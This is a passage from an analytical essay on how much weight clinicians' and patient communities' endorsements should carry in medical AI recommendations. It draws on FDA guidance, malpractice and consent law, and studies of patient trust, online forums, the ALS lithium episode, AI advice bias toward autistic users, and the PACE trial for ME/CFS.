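In the experiment reported in DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on trust and validity. The inaccurate ones did not differ significantly from the doctors', and there were no significant differences in willingness to follow the advice. The experiment therefore does not support the rest of the headline, which claims that patients trust AI more "even when it's wrong". More worryingly, participants rated the inaccurate AI answers only 0.2 points less trustworthy than the accurate ones. An endorsement score from a panel of such readers would hardly distinguish good advice from bad.

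The experiment is weaker evidence that clinicians are good at spotting dangerous answers. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so some of these answers may have been vague and harmless. The physicians also seem to have reacted to the source of the answers. Three who knew which answers came from the AI rated them significantly lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference on any of these measures. A hospital that wants clinicians to check a system's recommendations should therefore hide who or what produced them.

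The participants were also not a patient community. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lacked the knowledge and emotional investment of people who have the condition. Someone who has taken warfarin for ten years might spot a mistake about diet or missed doses that a member of the public would overlook, but the experiment did not test this.

Unlike most other readers, clinicians are trained to recognise a fatal drug interaction. This is a reason to let them block a recommendation, usually through a clinical minimum. A recommendation that falls below this minimum level of clinician endorsement or evidence of safety is excluded whatever its other scores. Clinicians' training is a much weaker reason to give them more say in choosing between two safe recommendations.

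### Answering for harm

A licensing board can stop a clinician from practising, and an injured patient can sue her, whereas a member of a patient forum who recommends a treatment rarely risks either. This accountability gives clinicians a reason to take care, and patients benefit from knowing whom to hold responsible.

US regulation of medical software partly reflects this reasoning. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its non-binding guidance on software that supports medical decisions. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for health professionals is not a medical device, and so avoids device regulation, if it meets four criteria:

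- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings or continuous glucose readings;
- it works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement; and
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

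Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. The same advice on anticoagulants could therefore be exempt when shown to a cardiologist but count as a device function when shown to her patient. Under separate policies, the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for some lower-risk products.

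The assumption is that the professional acts as a check. The FDA returned to the point in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. As National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains, a professional may be better placed to recognise a questionable answer, while a patient may rely on it more heavily. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive. It is also considering whether to evaluate these products in a way that resembles how physicians earn their credentials. The paper imposes no new requirements. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

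Clinicians are not always a reliable check. The guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The risk is greater when time is short, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption.

The FDA's guidance affects how software can present combined clinician and patient judgements, because it treats a list of options differently from a single recommendation. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets the third criterion, but a specific directive does not. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that this rule also appeared in the 2022 version, and calls the latest changes to the criterion "a bit confusing". The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements against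 software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In a preference-sensitive decision, a system that merged the two groups' scores and showed the clinician only the highest-scoring option would seem to fall outside this exception. But the boundary is unclear, because one of the FDA's examples of acceptable software assigns people with chronic back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, and patients could reasonably differ over that choice.

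The FDA also expects the information to come from sources that the medical or scientific community accepts, such as peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and textbooks. One of its examples allows software to use the individual patient's preferences, but none uses endorsements from a patient community. A developer who built such endorsements into a system would have to argue that they qualify.

The guidance does not determine who is liable when a recommendation leads to harm. In the United States, that depends largely on malpractice law, under which a clinician must generally give the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given. She can be liable for following harmful software advice if such a colleague would have seen the problem, or for rejecting good advice that the colleague would have taken. The developer may also be liable if the product was defective. The FDA's fourth criterion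 makes it harder for a clinician to blame exempt software, since the exemption assumes that she could check its reasoning.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that medical groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That may well be true, but as developers take on more of this responsibility, clinicians have a weaker claim to authority based on bearing it.

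Accountability can also distort clinicians' advice. The malpractice test compares a clinician with other clinicians, so customary care is the safer choice for her even when a patient would prefer something else. Consent law only partly offsets this. Patients' reactions add another pressure. In an experiment reported in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025), 1,606 US adults imagined receiving the results of a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist advised a repeat scan in six months, participants' agreement with that advice averaged 4.57 on a six-point scale if no AI was involved, 4.55 if an AI system agreed, and 4.01 if the AI had recommended further tests immediately. There was no similar drop when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI. Real patients might react differently, but a radiologist who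 wants to keep patients' confidence has a reason to go along with an AI system that recommends too many tests.

The argument from accountability is also weaker when the clinicians sit on a panel. A clinician who treats a patient badly can be sued or lose their licence. A cardiologist who endorses recommendations for a developer is not treating anyone and will probably never learn what happened to the people who received the advice. Accountability is therefore a good reason to let the treating clinician refuse to carry out a recommendation, but a weak reason to give a panel's endorsement score a high weight.

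### Patients who want a clinician involved

Patients might prefer that clinicians have the larger say, in which case giving clinicians more weight would respect patients' wishes. The best evidence on what patients want from medical AI is a choice experiment by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of hypothetical visits and picked one from each. The visits varied at random in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved it.

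Performance had the largest effect. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI was better than a specialist than when it was worse than a general practitioner. Compared with the same baseline, the gain was 24.8 points for an AI as good as a specialist and 19.1 for one as good as a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification each added 11.1, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

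The ranking depends partly on the range of performance the researchers chose. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a system worse than a general practitioner. Improving a system from matching a general practitioner to beating specialists adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), which is less than the effect of having a clinician present. For a buyer choosing among competent systems, patients' wish for a clinician may therefore matter more than the ranking suggests.

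However, patients can want a clinician involved without wanting the clinician's values to decide. In the experiment, the clinician represented human oversight of the AI. The patient and clinician didn't disagree about which outcome mattered more in any version of the visit, and a rash is unlikely to raise that question. Two small interview studies covered by *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* come closer to addressing it. Ten patients in Denmark accepted AI in general practice as long as their doctor kept the central role in decisions. Twenty people who had knee replacement surgery wanted AI and clinicians to work together, but also wanted to determine their own care. Most patients could consistently want both a clinician's involvement and control over their own care.

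Patients' trust in a clinician also does not show that the clinician's judgement is sound. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients tend to trust clinicians more when the clinicians seem empathetic and communicative and know them well, and that this trust does not directly track competence. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted accurate AI answers more when the answers were labelled as written by a doctor. A hospital could therefore gain patients' trust by advertising that doctors endorse its system, even if their endorsement had not improved the advice. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the choice experiment, told Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, that clinicians have a part in making sure AI is used properly but that "there are limits to what clinicians can do".

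### Guessing what patients want

Clinicians might still deserve authority over values if they reliably knew what their patients would choose. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argued that doctors often misjudge this, and that doing so is a kind of misdiagnosis.

Prostate surgery shows how this can happen. In the early 1980s, US regions differed widely in how often surgeons removed part of an enlarged but non-cancerous prostate. According to *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, the differences came from urologists' local theories about the operation's benefits and harms, and patients usually followed their advice. In the late 1980s, studies showed that the operation made urination easier and less frequent, but caused incontinence and sexual problems much more often than doctors had realised. On average, patients wanted the operation less often than surgeons were performing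 it.

The urologists had underestimated the operation's harms, a mistake that better studies could correct. Their other mistake was to decide for their patients how much loss of sexual function was acceptable in exchange for easier urination. They could have learned that only by asking the men, not by studying the operation's effects. Even a perfect estimate of the average would not have been enough, because the men differed so much in what they valued that some would have been right to have the operation and others to refuse it.

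In the urologists' defence, they had met many men who had lived with the results of surgery, and a man deciding for the first time had not. But urologists learn about those results from what patients report at follow-up visits, while the men who had the surgery know them first-hand.

An endorsement score does not distinguish between the two kinds of judgement. When a cardiologist declines to endorse warfarin for a patient, she may think it will prevent few strokes, or that preventing strokes is not worth the bleeding. The arguments from knowledge and safety give her strong authority on how many strokes and bleeds to expect and whether the drug is dangerous for this patient, but much less on whether preventing one stroke is worth two severe bleeds. The physicians and patients in Nova Scotia disagreed about that trade-off, and the patients were the ones at risk.

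## Why patient communities' endorsement should count, and where it falls short

### Bearing the consequences

If a cardiologist misjudges how much risk of bleeding is worth accepting to prevent a stroke, her patient suffers the harm. People generally have the final say over risks to their own bodies, which is why doctors need their consent to operate. When a system's advice depends on someone's view of how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, there is a strong case for using the view of the patients at risk of both.

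However, this argument directly supports the authority of the person being treated, and only indirectly that of her patient community. Other people with atrial fibrillation do not bear the consequences of her treatment any more than her cardiologist does. If nobody has asked her what she wants, their endorsement is useful as a guess. It may be a better guess than the cardiologist's, since they have faced the same choice, but her own preference should override it once she states one.

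Treatment also affects people outside the patient community. Unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, and models often agreed to them in the simulated emergency visits. Insurers or taxpayers pay for unneeded scans. Carers belong to the community and bear some of the consequences, but an exhausted daughter may want a different treatment for her father than he does. Patients with a lot at stake have a reason to choose carefully, but they may still not know which drug works.

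### Learning from experience

Experiential knowledge is what people learn about a condition and its treatment by living with it. A man who has taken warfarin for years knows how often he forgets a dose and how the blood tests affect his working week. Much of this knowledge never reaches the evidence clinicians use, because clinic visits are short and trials measure only some of it.

AIDS activists in the United States used such knowledge to change medical research, as the sociologist Steven Epstein described in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the 1980s, researchers often barred people in drug trials from taking other medicines, so that they could attribute any effect to the drug under test. Activists pointed out that people with a fatal disease would not give up medicines that might keep them alive, and that some would take them secretly. The rule could therefore make the data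 less reliable. The activists also taught themselves enough virology and trial design to argue with researchers in technical terms, which set them apart from other activists who had not studied these subjects.

Online posts now offer experiential knowledge on a large scale. In *AskGLP1*, Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract side effects from Reddit posts and WebMD reviews about GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy), which treat diabetes and obesity. They compared 137,784 posts and 1,767 reviews that mentioned a side effect with 295,786 reports in the FDA's database of suspected side effects. Fatigue appeared in 14.1% of the posts and 15.6% of the reviews, but in only 3.4% of the FDA reports. Aversion to food was also more prominent online, while pancreatitis and pain at the injection site were more prominent in the FDA's data. The pattern persisted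 when the researchers counted only FDA reports from consumers, so the fact that manufacturers file most of the reports does not explain it.

Anyone relying on the FDA's database alone would underestimate how much tiredness matters to people on these drugs. The comparison did not test whether clinical trials also missed it.

The same posts would mislead anyone who used them to choose between drugs. Nausea appeared in 38.3% of posts about semaglutide and 29.1% of those about tirzepatide, yet rates were similar in head-to-head trials. Fatigue appeared in 14.2% of posts about Wegovy and 10.7% of those about Ozempic, although both are brands of semaglutide. Doctors prescribe Wegovy for weight loss and Ozempic for diabetes, so the gap may reflect who takes each brand, what dose they take, or what they choose to write about.

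Experienced patients can also apply what they know to one person's problem. Feng He (2026), in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, studied 337 discussions involving AI on House086, China's largest online forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer. In one discussion, a member's doctor had advised against a treatment for a condition other than lymphoma, but an AI tool strongly recommended it. Other members explained that the treatment came in two forms, and that only one carried particular risks for people with weakened immune systems. The member then went to other clinicians, who acted in line with what the AI tool and the forum had said.

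In another discussion, an AI tool had alarmed a member about a very low laboratory result, and someone on the forum tried to reassure them by suggesting that the tool had misread the report. The researcher checked the uploaded image and found that the tool had read it correctly. The result was abnormal enough to warrant concern. Members of the same forum can resolve a conflict between a doctor and a chatbot, but they can also wrongly reassure someone who needs help, so clinicians should still check their factual claims.

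### Unfair disbelief

Clinicians may also lack patients' knowledge because they do not believe what patients tell them. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, analyse this problem using Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand or explain an experience because prejudice has kept society from developing shared concepts for it.

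Kidd and Carel argue that negative stereotypes and the way modern healthcare is organised make ill people especially vulnerable to both. *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare* quotes their earlier point that clinicians may see patients as "cognitively unreliable, emotionally compromised, or existentially unstable". Philosophers have made the same argument about particular groups, including people with mental disorders (*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*) and people with ME/CFS (*Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*).

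Xue and colleagues matched the wording of posts about GLP-1 drugs to MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms, but found no suitable match for "food noise", a common phrase for constant, intrusive thoughts about eating. This gap in vocabulary may have nothing to do with prejudice, so it need not be an injustice. But an experience without a code is easy to leave out of the data. Patients' suggestions can be left out of a panel in a similar way, because its members can endorse only the recommendations they are shown. If clinicians write all the options and omit one that patients would have suggested, even a community weight of 1 will not add it.

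Epistemic injustice is a weaker argument for giving patient communities' judgements a high weight than it first appears. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* points out that some stereotyping is justified, because clinicians need reliable generalisations to diagnose. Doubting a patient is unjust only if she deserved more credibility than she got. Kidd and Carel start from patients' persistent complaints about not being heard, which are good evidence of a problem but cannot show how often the disbelief was unfair. Where it was unfair, the remedy is to judge what patients say on its merits. Extra weight given as compensation would apply to a community's mistaken claims as well as its sound ones, and would not make any patient's own doctor listen to her.

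The argument does give developers a reason to ask patients what could go wrong. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, gathered the views of 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The researchers list epistemic injustice among the harms participants feared from medical AI, and argue that the people exposed to such harms are better placed to describe them.

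### Advice to stay at home

A study of autistic users shows a kind of harm that they can identify and an accuracy score would miss. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, asked six language models for help with everyday social choices. In one scenario, a tired worker wonders whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The researchers asked the models many such questions with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and also with statements of stereotypical traits, and collected 345,000 answers.

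When a user disclosed autism, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised it 74.4% of the time with the disclosure and 15.5% of the time without it. Most of the models also became more likely to recommend avoiding confrontations, sticking with familiar choices and staying at home instead of going on a date. Newer models may behave differently.

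Going home and going for drinks are both reasonable, so neither could be marked wrong against an answer key. A clinician who checked the answers one at a time might approve them all. The researchers found the pattern by comparing thousands of answers, but they could not determine from the comparison whether the pattern was harmful. To investigate that, they interviewed 11 autistic adults and showed them examples of how the advice changed.

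Some interviewees found the cautious advice infantilising. "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you," one said. Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, because they thought such advice could do real damage. But a third appreciated the caution, preferring not to be pushed into something that would lead to burnout. The interviews show a possible harm, but not how many autistic people would consider it one.

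Several interviewees assumed from the bar charts that the models' reasoning was biased or condescending, then judged it more kindly after reading the models' explanations. But the ValuePrism results showed that an even-handed explanation can accompany an unbalanced recommendation, so a developer who wants to know whether a community endorses the advice itself should ask before showing the explanation.

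People with a condition do not notice every harm. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) had 17 people with experience of depression try a chatbot based on GPT-4o in one-hour sessions. The researchers reported a stark difference between the participants' excitement and the concerns raised in earlier work, which included inaccurate information and over-reliance on the technology. An hour is too short for anyone to experience over-reliance, so the participants' enthusiasm is little evidence against that concern.

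### Changing what is decided

Asking patients is pointless if their answers change nothing. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014), in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, tested whether patients' answers make a difference. They ran a randomised trial in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with 145,000 people. The regional health authority required its six local health centres to set priorities for improving chronic disease care. Each centre chose from 37 quality indicators, and its choices went into its contract with the authority.

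At all six centres, patients first spent a day discussing their care, and each voted for five indicators. The researchers then randomly assigned three centres to involve patients in the decision. Professionals there saw the patients' votes and deliberated for two days with five or six of the patients. At the other three centres, professionals deliberated for two days without patients and did not see the votes. 83 patients and 89 professionals took part. Only 13% of the professionals were physicians; the rest were managers, nurses and other health workers.

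To measure agreement, the researchers ranked the indicators by how many patients chose them and by how many professionals did, then correlated the two rankings. At the centres that involved patients, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.69. At the others it barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The 41% increase in agreement reported in the paper is a difference of 0.41 in the correlation, not a percentage of the starting value.

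The priorities also differed. Centres that involved patients put more emphasis on access to primary care, support for self-care, patients' participation in treatment decisions, and partnerships with community organisations. Centres that did not put more emphasis on reducing emergency visits, collaboration between healthcare organisations, and the technical quality of care for single diseases. A timely appointment was the patients' second-highest priority, but no professional at the centres without patient involvement chose it.

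Patients also changed their priorities, moving towards self-care support, which professionals favoured, and away from respect and empathy, which few professionals supported. Some of the agreement therefore came from patients dropping a concern that had mattered to them when they voted on their own. A developer who collects endorsements only after the two groups have talked could miss such concerns.

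Involving patients added an average of $9,427 per centre, or 17%, to the cost of setting priorities, and reaching agreement took 10% longer. Professionals who had chosen indicators with patients were as willing to use those indicators as professionals who had chosen alone, although the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

*The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, calls this the most rigorous study it found. Even so, the trial shows only that involvement changes decisions. The researchers did not measure whether it improves care. People who deliberate together for two days will probably agree more afterwards, whether or not they have chosen well. The trial also tested deliberation combined with feedback on the patients' votes. Developers who survey two separate panels and combine the scores with a community weight leave out the discussion,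 so they can't assume the same effect.

Giving patients more influence could make some advice worse. In *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, a study of primary care for heart disease in Quebec, patients cared less than clinicians about whether their clinic promoted healthy habits. Professionals in the trial also prioritized advice on physical activity more than patients did. The physicians surveyed about preventive care already gave such advice too little attention, and weighting the community's judgements heavily might reduce it further. Advice to lose weight could add just as many years of life even if patients have good reasons to dislike hearing it.

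### Who posts and who stops

The people who write on a forum are not a representative sample of the people with a condition. They have the time, the language and the wish to write, and a few of them write a great deal. Xue and colleagues could not tell how many people wrote the Reddit posts they studied, and only 9.3% of the posts from which they extracted data stated the writer's age group. Some accounts may not belong to patients. On the lymphoma forum, one account that appeared to be promotional started 45 of the 396 AI-related discussions first collected and produced over 80% of the mentions of two AI tools.

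A forum's endorsement score can also be skewed by who leaves. Suppose that 100 people take a drug, and 70 do well and 30 do badly. If one in ten of those who do well keeps posting, and half of those who do badly, the forum has 7 satisfied members and 15 dissatisfied ones. If each endorses the drug according to their own result, its score is 7/22, or 0.32, whereas all 100 people would have given it 0.70. In a disease that kills quickly, the error can run the other way, because the people whom a treatment failed have died and can't post.

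He notes that many members of the lymphoma forum return after their initial crisis and that newer members benefit from their experience. But those who return are probably not typical of everyone who recovered, and patients who died can no longer contribute.

How much it matters whether community members are typical patients depends on what the developer wants from the community. A single well-described report is enough to start an investigation into an unknown side effect, even if its writer is not typical. An endorsement score is meant to estimate the share of a group that would endorse a recommendation, so it depends directly on who is sampled. Clinician panels have the same weakness when they are convenience samples, as in the ValuePrism study.

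Careful recruitment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Boivin and colleagues advertised openly, paid participants and selected patients at random within groups defined by age, gender, health and social circumstances. About 15% of the patients who voted had only a primary education, but none of the 17 who deliberated with professionals did. That could be chance in such a small group, but it still left patients with so little schooling out of the negotiation.

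### Lithium and ALS

Communities can also be enthusiastic about a treatment that does not work. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement and usually kills within three years. In 2008, an Italian group reported that lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, seemed to slow it dramatically. All 44 patients in their trial took riluzole, which modestly extends survival, and 16 also took lithium. After 15 months, none of the 16 had died, compared with eight of the other 28. But the researchers had not used a placebo or stated how they assigned patients to the two groups, as *Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013) points out.

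Patients quickly began getting lithium from their physicians, according to *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* Within six months, 160 of them had gathered online to track their disease progression, blood lithium levels and side effects. They hoped to find out sooner than the medical establishment could whether the drug worked.

Many ALS patients were already recording their condition on the website PatientsLikeMe. *Mining Online Social Network Data for Biomedical Research* describes members tracking their progress there with clinical scales. Paul Wicks and colleagues used these records in a 2011 analysis of lithium. They could not assign patients to the drug at random, so they used an algorithm to match patients who took it with similar patients who did not, and found that those on lithium did no better.

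This evidence was useful but not conclusive. Patients reported their own data and knew what they were taking, and those who sought out lithium may have differed from the others in ways the matching algorithm could not account for. Two trials had already ended early when the analysis was published in 2011. Researchers stopped a randomised trial of 88 patients because lithium was so unlikely to show a benefit, and a trial of 171 patients ended after 117 of them discontinued. In 2012, a randomised trial of 133 patients found no benefit.

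Between 2009 and 2011, the LiCALS trial randomly assigned 214 patients at ten UK centres to lithium or a placebo. After 18 months, 54 of the 107 patients on lithium were alive, compared with 63 of the 107 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adverse events led 29 patients to stop taking lithium and 12 to stop taking the placebo. The trial was too small to rule out a slight benefit, but it ruled out one anywhere near as large as the Italian results had suggested.

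A panel of ALS patients in 2008 might well have given lithium a high endorsement score, and it would have been wrong about the drug's effect. Physicians prescribed it, so the episode is a warning about both groups' endorsement. The patients' records helped to correct the mistake. *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies* presents the case as a model of how patient-run studies, analyses by a website and randomised trials can complement one another. A developer can likewise use a community's structured records, but not its endorsement, as early evidence of whether a treatment works.

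The patients may have had good reason to try lithium. Someone who expects to live for two years may reasonably accept the side effects of a drug that will probably do nothing, because she could lose the chance to benefit if she waits for a trial. That is a judgement about values, and the later trial results don't show that she was wrong to make it in 2008. But if she only says that she endorses lithium, we can't tell whether she thinks it works or thinks it is worth a try.

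Her choice can still harm later patients. *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* describes ALS patients who took creatine when they were supposed to be on a placebo, and others who compared side effects to work out who was getting the real drug. Both make a trial's results harder to trust, though the article describes such behaviour as understandable from an advocate's point of view.

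### Disagreement within a community

The autistic interviewees disagreed about whether cautious advice was supportive or harmful, and the same person sometimes welcomed it in one situation and resented it in another. Physicians disagree too, as their answers to the ValuePrism cases showed, so disagreement is no reason to ignore patients in particular. A community score near 0.5 may even indicate that the decision is preference-sensitive. But the score doesn't show who is on each side. If people with severe symptoms endorse a treatment and people with mild symptoms reject it, the average describes neither group, so a developer needs to see their scores separately.

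Even a unanimous community may be wrong about what one of its members wants. The models that told autistic users to stay at home treated a diagnosis as a guide to a person's wishes, and one interviewee objected that this "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". A system that gives the community's view a high weight could make the same mistake with better data. Unless it can predict a user's own preferences, it should treat the community's view as a default that the user can easily replace. One way to allow this is the form or menu that two interviewees asked for, where they could enter information about themselves, such as their traits and what they were working on.

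## Deciding which questions each group should answer

Clinicians usually know more about what treatments do, and patients live with the results, so many writers propose dividing the questions between them. Clinicians would use the evidence to determine which options are medically reasonable and what each is likely to do, and patients would decide which outcome is worth pursuing. Macri and Roberts (2023) follow this pattern in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, a guide for clinicians considering AI in a patient's care. The clinician explains the illness, asks what matters most to the patient and reviews every clinically appropriate option. The two then choose the option that best fits the patient's values.

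For many decisions, a developer can have clinicians answer the questions of fact and patients answer the questions of value. If every question were purely one or the other, a developer would hardly need a community weight between 0 and 1. But this division fails when value judgements have already shaped the evidence.

### Consultations, guidelines and consent law

In 1992, the bioethicists Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the relationship between doctor and patient. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, summarise them:

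- paternalistic: the doctor decides what is best for the patient, even against her preferences;
- informative: the doctor supplies the facts, and the patient chooses according to her own values;
- interpretive: the doctor also helps the patient work out what her values are; and
- deliberative: the doctor discusses with the patient which values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade her but not coerce her.

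The informative model divides the questions most plainly, but it assumes that the patient already knows what she values. That may not be true of someone who learned last week that she has cancer. A doctor using the interpretive or deliberative model can help her work out her values, but he may also impose his own, especially if she is overwhelmed.

Zohny and colleagues had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style about the same 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. In the paternalistic version, the doctor recommended removing the whole breast as the most definitive treatment. In the deliberative version, the doctor suggested removing only the tumour and then giving radiotherapy, which would preserve her appearance and disrupt her life less. The medical facts were the same in both, but the recommended operation changed with the style. A developer who picks a chatbot's communication style may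 therefore also be deciding who answers the question of value. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines too, so the exercise doesn't show how real patients would respond.

The way a system ranks treatments can have the same effect. Zohny and colleagues cite an earlier objection to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by quality of life. Choosing to rank treatments this way is a value judgement, even though how long patients live is a factual matter.

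Guideline panels divide the questions for whole populations. Many use GRADE, a method for turning studies into recommendations. Reviewers first rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They start randomised trials at high and lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results, or participants who differ from the people the guideline is for. The panel then works through GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, a list of questions about the size of the benefits and harms, how much patients value the main outcomes, whether the balance favours the treatment, and practical matters such as cost, fairness and feasibility. Panels usually make a strong recommendation if they think nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, and a conditional one if the choice depends on what each patient values.

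The framework has a separate entry for patients' values, but panel members make value judgements before they reach it, when they choose which outcomes to review and which of these are critical. If they leave out an outcome that patients care about, the reviewers will not look for evidence on it.

UK consent law has a similar structure. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any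 reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgement. Neil McCulloch died of a heart condition at 39, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had not thought them appropriate for him, partly because he was not in pain when she saw him. The court held that she did not have to mention them, because responsible medical opinion supported her. It gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and, with the same support, considers four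 of them reasonable. The doctor has to tell the patient about those four but not the other six.

Under the two judgments, doctors decide which treatments to offer and patients choose among them. But doctors may leave out a treatment because they think its benefit is too small to justify the burden, which is a judgement about values.

### Decision aids

Patient decision aids, such as leaflets, videos and websites, put the division into practice by setting out the options and the evidence on their benefits and harms, and by helping people work out what matters to them. A Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement.

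| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice that matched the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |

Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by about a minute and a half. People who used aids regretted their decisions no less than people who had usual care.

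These results are good evidence that many patients can do their part if someone gives them the facts in a usable form. But only about a tenth of the trials supplied the result that matters most for the division, whether patients' choices matched their values. The trials also didn't test whether the aids listed the right outcomes, because someone chose those outcomes before any patient saw the aids. The division is easiest to apply when patients and clinicians agree on which outcomes matter and which studies to trust. In the dispute over exercise treatment for ME/CFS, many patients and clinicians disagreed about both.

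### What counts as recovery

ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) is a disabling long-term illness with no known cause or diagnostic test. People with it have severe fatigue, unrefreshing sleep and difficulty thinking. They also commonly have post-exertional malaise, in which even slight physical or mental effort worsens their symptoms. In graded exercise therapy (GET), a patient starts at a level of activity she can manage and gradually increases it.

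In 2007, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommended offering graded exercise therapy (GET) or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to people with mild or moderate ME/CFS. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE reverses advice on exercise therapy for treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, NICE chose these treatments because they had "the clearest research evidence of benefit".

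The PACE trial, published in 2011, was the largest test of these treatments. *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* describes how the researchers involved patients in its design by working with the charity Action for ME, whose chief executive joined the trial's management committee. They also added a pacing group, in which patients would keep their activity within the energy they had, because the charity's members had rated pacing the most helpful approach.

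The researchers randomly assigned 641 adults to four groups. All had access to specialist medical care, and three groups also received up to 15 sessions of GET, CBT or pacing. After a year, people in the GET and CBT groups reported less fatigue and better physical function than those in the other two.

The number of patients counted as improved or recovered depended on the thresholds the trial's researchers chose, and their reports did not use the ones in the protocol, the plan they had published in 2007. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) obtained data through a freedom of information request and applied the protocol's thresholds in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*. They report that the researchers replaced the main outcome measure in May 2010, several months after data collection ended. The researchers have said only that they changed the definition of recovery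 before the analysis. Physical function is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores better.

| | Protocol | Published reports |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function needed to count as improved | At least 75, or a 50% rise | A rise of at least 8 points |
| Improved with GET | 21% | 61% |
| Improved with specialist care alone | 10% | 45% |
| Physical function needed to count as recovered | At least 85 | At least 60 |
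| Recovered with GET | 3–7% in every group | 22% |
| Recovered with specialist care alone | 3–7% in every group | 7% |

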